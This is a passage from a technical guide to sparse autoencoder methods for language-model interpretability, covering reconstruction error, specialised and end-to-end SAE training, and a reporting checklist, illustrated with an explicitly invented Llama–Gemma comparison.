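| Model | Content FVU, ordinary tokens: standard | Filtered | Loss with reconstruction, all tokens: standard | Filtered |
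|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.136 | 0.134 | 4.11 | 5.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 | 0.195 | 3.04 | 3.77 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.229 | 0.228 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.278 | 0.343 | 2.50 | 2.87 |

Filtering out extreme tokens reduced the error on ordinary tokens by at most 2%, and in Qwen it raised that error by 23% for no obvious reason. The filtered SAEs failed in all four models when the extreme tokens were included again.

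Allowing more active latents per token (a larger k) can worsen an SAE's reconstruction of extreme tokens that were excluded from its training. For the released Qwen-Scope SAEs at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, raising k from 50 to 100 lowers content FVU from 0.247 to 0.214 when the evaluation excludes extreme tokens, but raises it from 178 to 243 when they are included. Anyone who splices in an SAE trained on filtered activations should keep the original activations at the tokens excluded from training and report the cutoff.

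Some image models avoid the extreme values because their designers added spare "register" tokens that can store such information. In the version of DINOv2 with registers, PC1's share is 4%, compared with 96% in the ordinary version, and total and content FVU are nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.44. But content FVU is lower in the ordinary version, at 0.34, so registers make the score easier to interpret without making the activations easier to reconstruct.

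### A slower encoder

An SAE's encoder picks features in one pass, and a search can often find a more accurate reconstruction with the same dictionary. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* uses gradient pursuit, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that best matches the remaining error, readjusting the strengths of all chosen features each time, until it has used as many features as the encoder did. This lowered total FVU by only 3–5% in Gemma-2-9B and left nonlinear FVU almost unchanged.

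The researchers suspect the search mostly corrected easy errors such as shrinkage. In the toy example, readjusting the strengths that the L1 penalty had shrunk would lower the squared error from 0.66 to 0.16, but no search could reduce it further with two features.

The search takes a lot of compute for such a small gain. *Beyond SAEs* gives timings for Pythia-160M in which an SAE using a related method, matching pursuit, took about 20 times as long as TopK to encode activations with a dictionary four times the activation's dimension, and about 84 times as long with a dictionary sixteen times the dimension. This may be practical for a study of a few thousand texts, but the search can also choose different features from the ones other researchers have already labelled.

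### SAEs for one subject

A dictionary of fixed size can reconstruct activations on medical text better if it is trained only on medical text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or some 50 million tokens, around 1% of the data used in Gemma Scope's smallest training runs. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than SAEs trained on general text and recovered more of the language model's prediction loss. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while the Gemma Scope features listed for comparison include ones for the words "often" and "get".

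Few subjects have a ready-made collection of that size. For their physics SAE, Muhamed and colleagues started with 9,200 tokens of physics text and used a search model to find 13.9 million tokens of related passages in a general web collection. At equal L0, this SAE raised the model's perplexity on physics text less than an SAE fine-tuned on the whole web collection did.

The method of choosing training text mattered. Selecting passages by keyword worked reasonably well on physics papers but much less well on physics questions in another format. Training repeatedly on the small starting set had the same weakness, because the SAE learned the layout of those texts along with their subject.

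Muhamed and colleagues also changed how the loss averages over tokens, so that badly reconstructed ones count for more:

tilted loss = (1/t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss))

For two tokens with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2, but the tilted loss with t = 2 is 2.66. Larger values of t bring it closer to the worst loss, 3. Using the tilted loss made the features better at detecting rare concepts, with similar perplexity, but less precise for controlling the model.

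A specialised SAE suits a study that stays within one subject. If the study compares medical with legal text, an SAE trained only on medicine would reconstruct the medical text better, which could bias the comparison.

### Training on the model's output

End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Chen and colleagues define the training method as passing the reconstruction through the model's remaining layers and minimising the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the original ones.

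End-to-end training takes more compute because every training step has to run the language model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that it typically quadruples the compute. Ordinary training can also stop running the model at the layer of interest and reuse the same activations for several SAEs. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that collecting activations takes up to 48 times as much compute with end-to-end training.

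His cheaper alternative trains on squared error as usual and adds the output loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

loss = ½ × (squared error + α × KL divergence)

One training method uses a loss equal to the squared error plus α times the KL divergence, and resets α on every batch so that the two terms are equal. If the squared error is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.2, α is 500. The squared error is important to keep because training on KL divergence alone tends to make the reconstruction worse, since many different activations can produce the same output.

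In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, this short fine-tuning removed 20–50% of the increase in loss caused by splicing in the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, it took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, but did worse at an L0 of 20. Fine-tuning the language model to suit the SAE, as Chen and colleagues do, gave slightly smaller gains, and it changes the model being studied. Combining the methods added little, and a very small correction to the SAE gave more than half of the benefit. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an easily corrected error.

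Better predictions did not reliably make the features more useful. For ReLU SAEs, fine-tuning improved scores for single-feature probing and for editing one attribute at a time, but lowered scores for removing a misleading cue from a classifier. The cue-removal test is one of two that Chanin's audit recommends against using, so the decline may be weak evidence that the features became less useful.

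*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains a map that predicts the next layer's activation, then checks the prediction by passing it through that layer's own SAE encoder. This takes about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary SAE training and does not require backpropagating through the language model.

For each token, *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the layer whose activation matters most to the prediction and reconstructs the activation only there. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 64 active features, the splice cost was −0.20 nats, so the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than without it. An ordinary TopK SAE had a splice cost of +0.10 nats. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gain to the SAE removing parts of the activation that do not help the prediction.

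But the method uses the actual next token to choose the layer, in testing as well as in training. A choice among nine layers can carry up to ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of information about that token, far more than the 0.20 nats gained. Zeng and colleagues reply that the activation itself depends only on the earlier text, but the choice of layer could still leak information about the next token. Until someone tests the method without using the next token to choose the layer, the negative splice cost is weak evidence of a better reconstruction.

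Training on output loss is most useful for circuits, where the features have to reproduce the model's behaviour. It helps less with a probe or a comparison of averages, because a concept that hardly affects the next token can still end up in the error term.

### What a feature-based study should report

The following procedure measures the error on the study's own question instead of relying on an SAE's published score.

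1. **Match the SAEs.** When comparing models, use the same relative depth, L0, width, sparsity rule and training text. Measure L0 on the study's texts, since published values can be off. If no exact match exists, use one SAE above and one below the target L0.
2. **State which tokens count.** Give the passage length, the treatment of start markers and any cutoff for extreme tokens.
3. **Report total and content FVU for each group of texts.** Estimate the average activation and PC1 once per model, from all the groups together. Give the squared error as well, because a group with little variance can have a high FVU and a small error.
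4. **Report splice cost in nats for each group,** next to the model's original loss.
5. **Repeat the measurement on the full activation and on the error term.**
6. **Repeat it with several seeds,** and give the range.

Step 5 is the most informative because a difference between groups in the error term equals the bias in a linear reading. The researcher uses separate texts to choose a direction w for the concept, then computes w·x, w·x̂ and w·ε on the study's texts. The last two must add up to the first, so checking the sum also catches coding mistakes.

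Other measurements need different checks. Probe accuracies on the reconstruction and the error do not sum to the accuracy on the full activation, so the researcher has to train a separate probe on each of the three. A count of how often a feature fires has no direct equivalent in the full activation, but the researcher can estimate the rates of missed and false firings by hand-labeling a sample of texts from each group. The researcher can run ablations and edits twice, once with the error term and once without it.

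Step 6 usually requires training new SAEs, since public suites rarely include several seeds. The project can be small. For example, Delisle and Tan trained each of their standard SAEs on five million tokens, with five seeds per model by default.

### An invented comparison of Llama and Gemma

Suppose a researcher has 400 polite letters and 400 rude ones, and wants to know whether Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B distinguishes the two kinds more strongly. The results in this example are invented. The researcher trains three SAEs per model at the middle layer, with the same text, width and L0, then divides each reading by that model's within-group standard deviation of w·x to put the models on one scale.

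| Invented result | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| L0 on the letters | 64 | 64 |
| Total FVU, polite / rude | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.14 |
| Content FVU, polite / rude | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.22 |
| Splice cost in nats, polite / rude | 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| Difference between groups, reconstruction (range over seeds) | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) | 1.20 (1.17–1.23) |
| Difference between groups, error term (range over seeds) | 0.35 (0.31–0.39) | 0.05 (0.02–0.08) |
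| Difference between groups, full activation | 1.25 | 1.25 |

From the reconstructions alone, Gemma's distinction looks a third stronger than Llama's. With 400 letters per group, each difference has a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap of 0.30 between the models is about three times its own standard error and would look well established. Results are also similar across seeds, because all three Llama SAEs miss the same part of the concept.

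The full activations show no difference between the models. The Llama SAEs leave 0.35 of the politeness distinction in the error term and the Gemma SAEs leave 0.05, which accounts for the whole gap between the feature-based measurements. On rude letters, Llama had a higher content FVU and a larger increase in loss when the SAE reconstructions were spliced in. These results suggested a problem, but they could not show whether the missing part concerned politeness or something else, such as slang.

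The researcher should therefore report that the two models distinguish the letters equally strongly to within roughly 0.2, and that Llama's features capture 72% of the distinction while Gemma's capture 96%. If the full activations had also differed by 0.30, the original conclusion would have held regardless of the FVUs.
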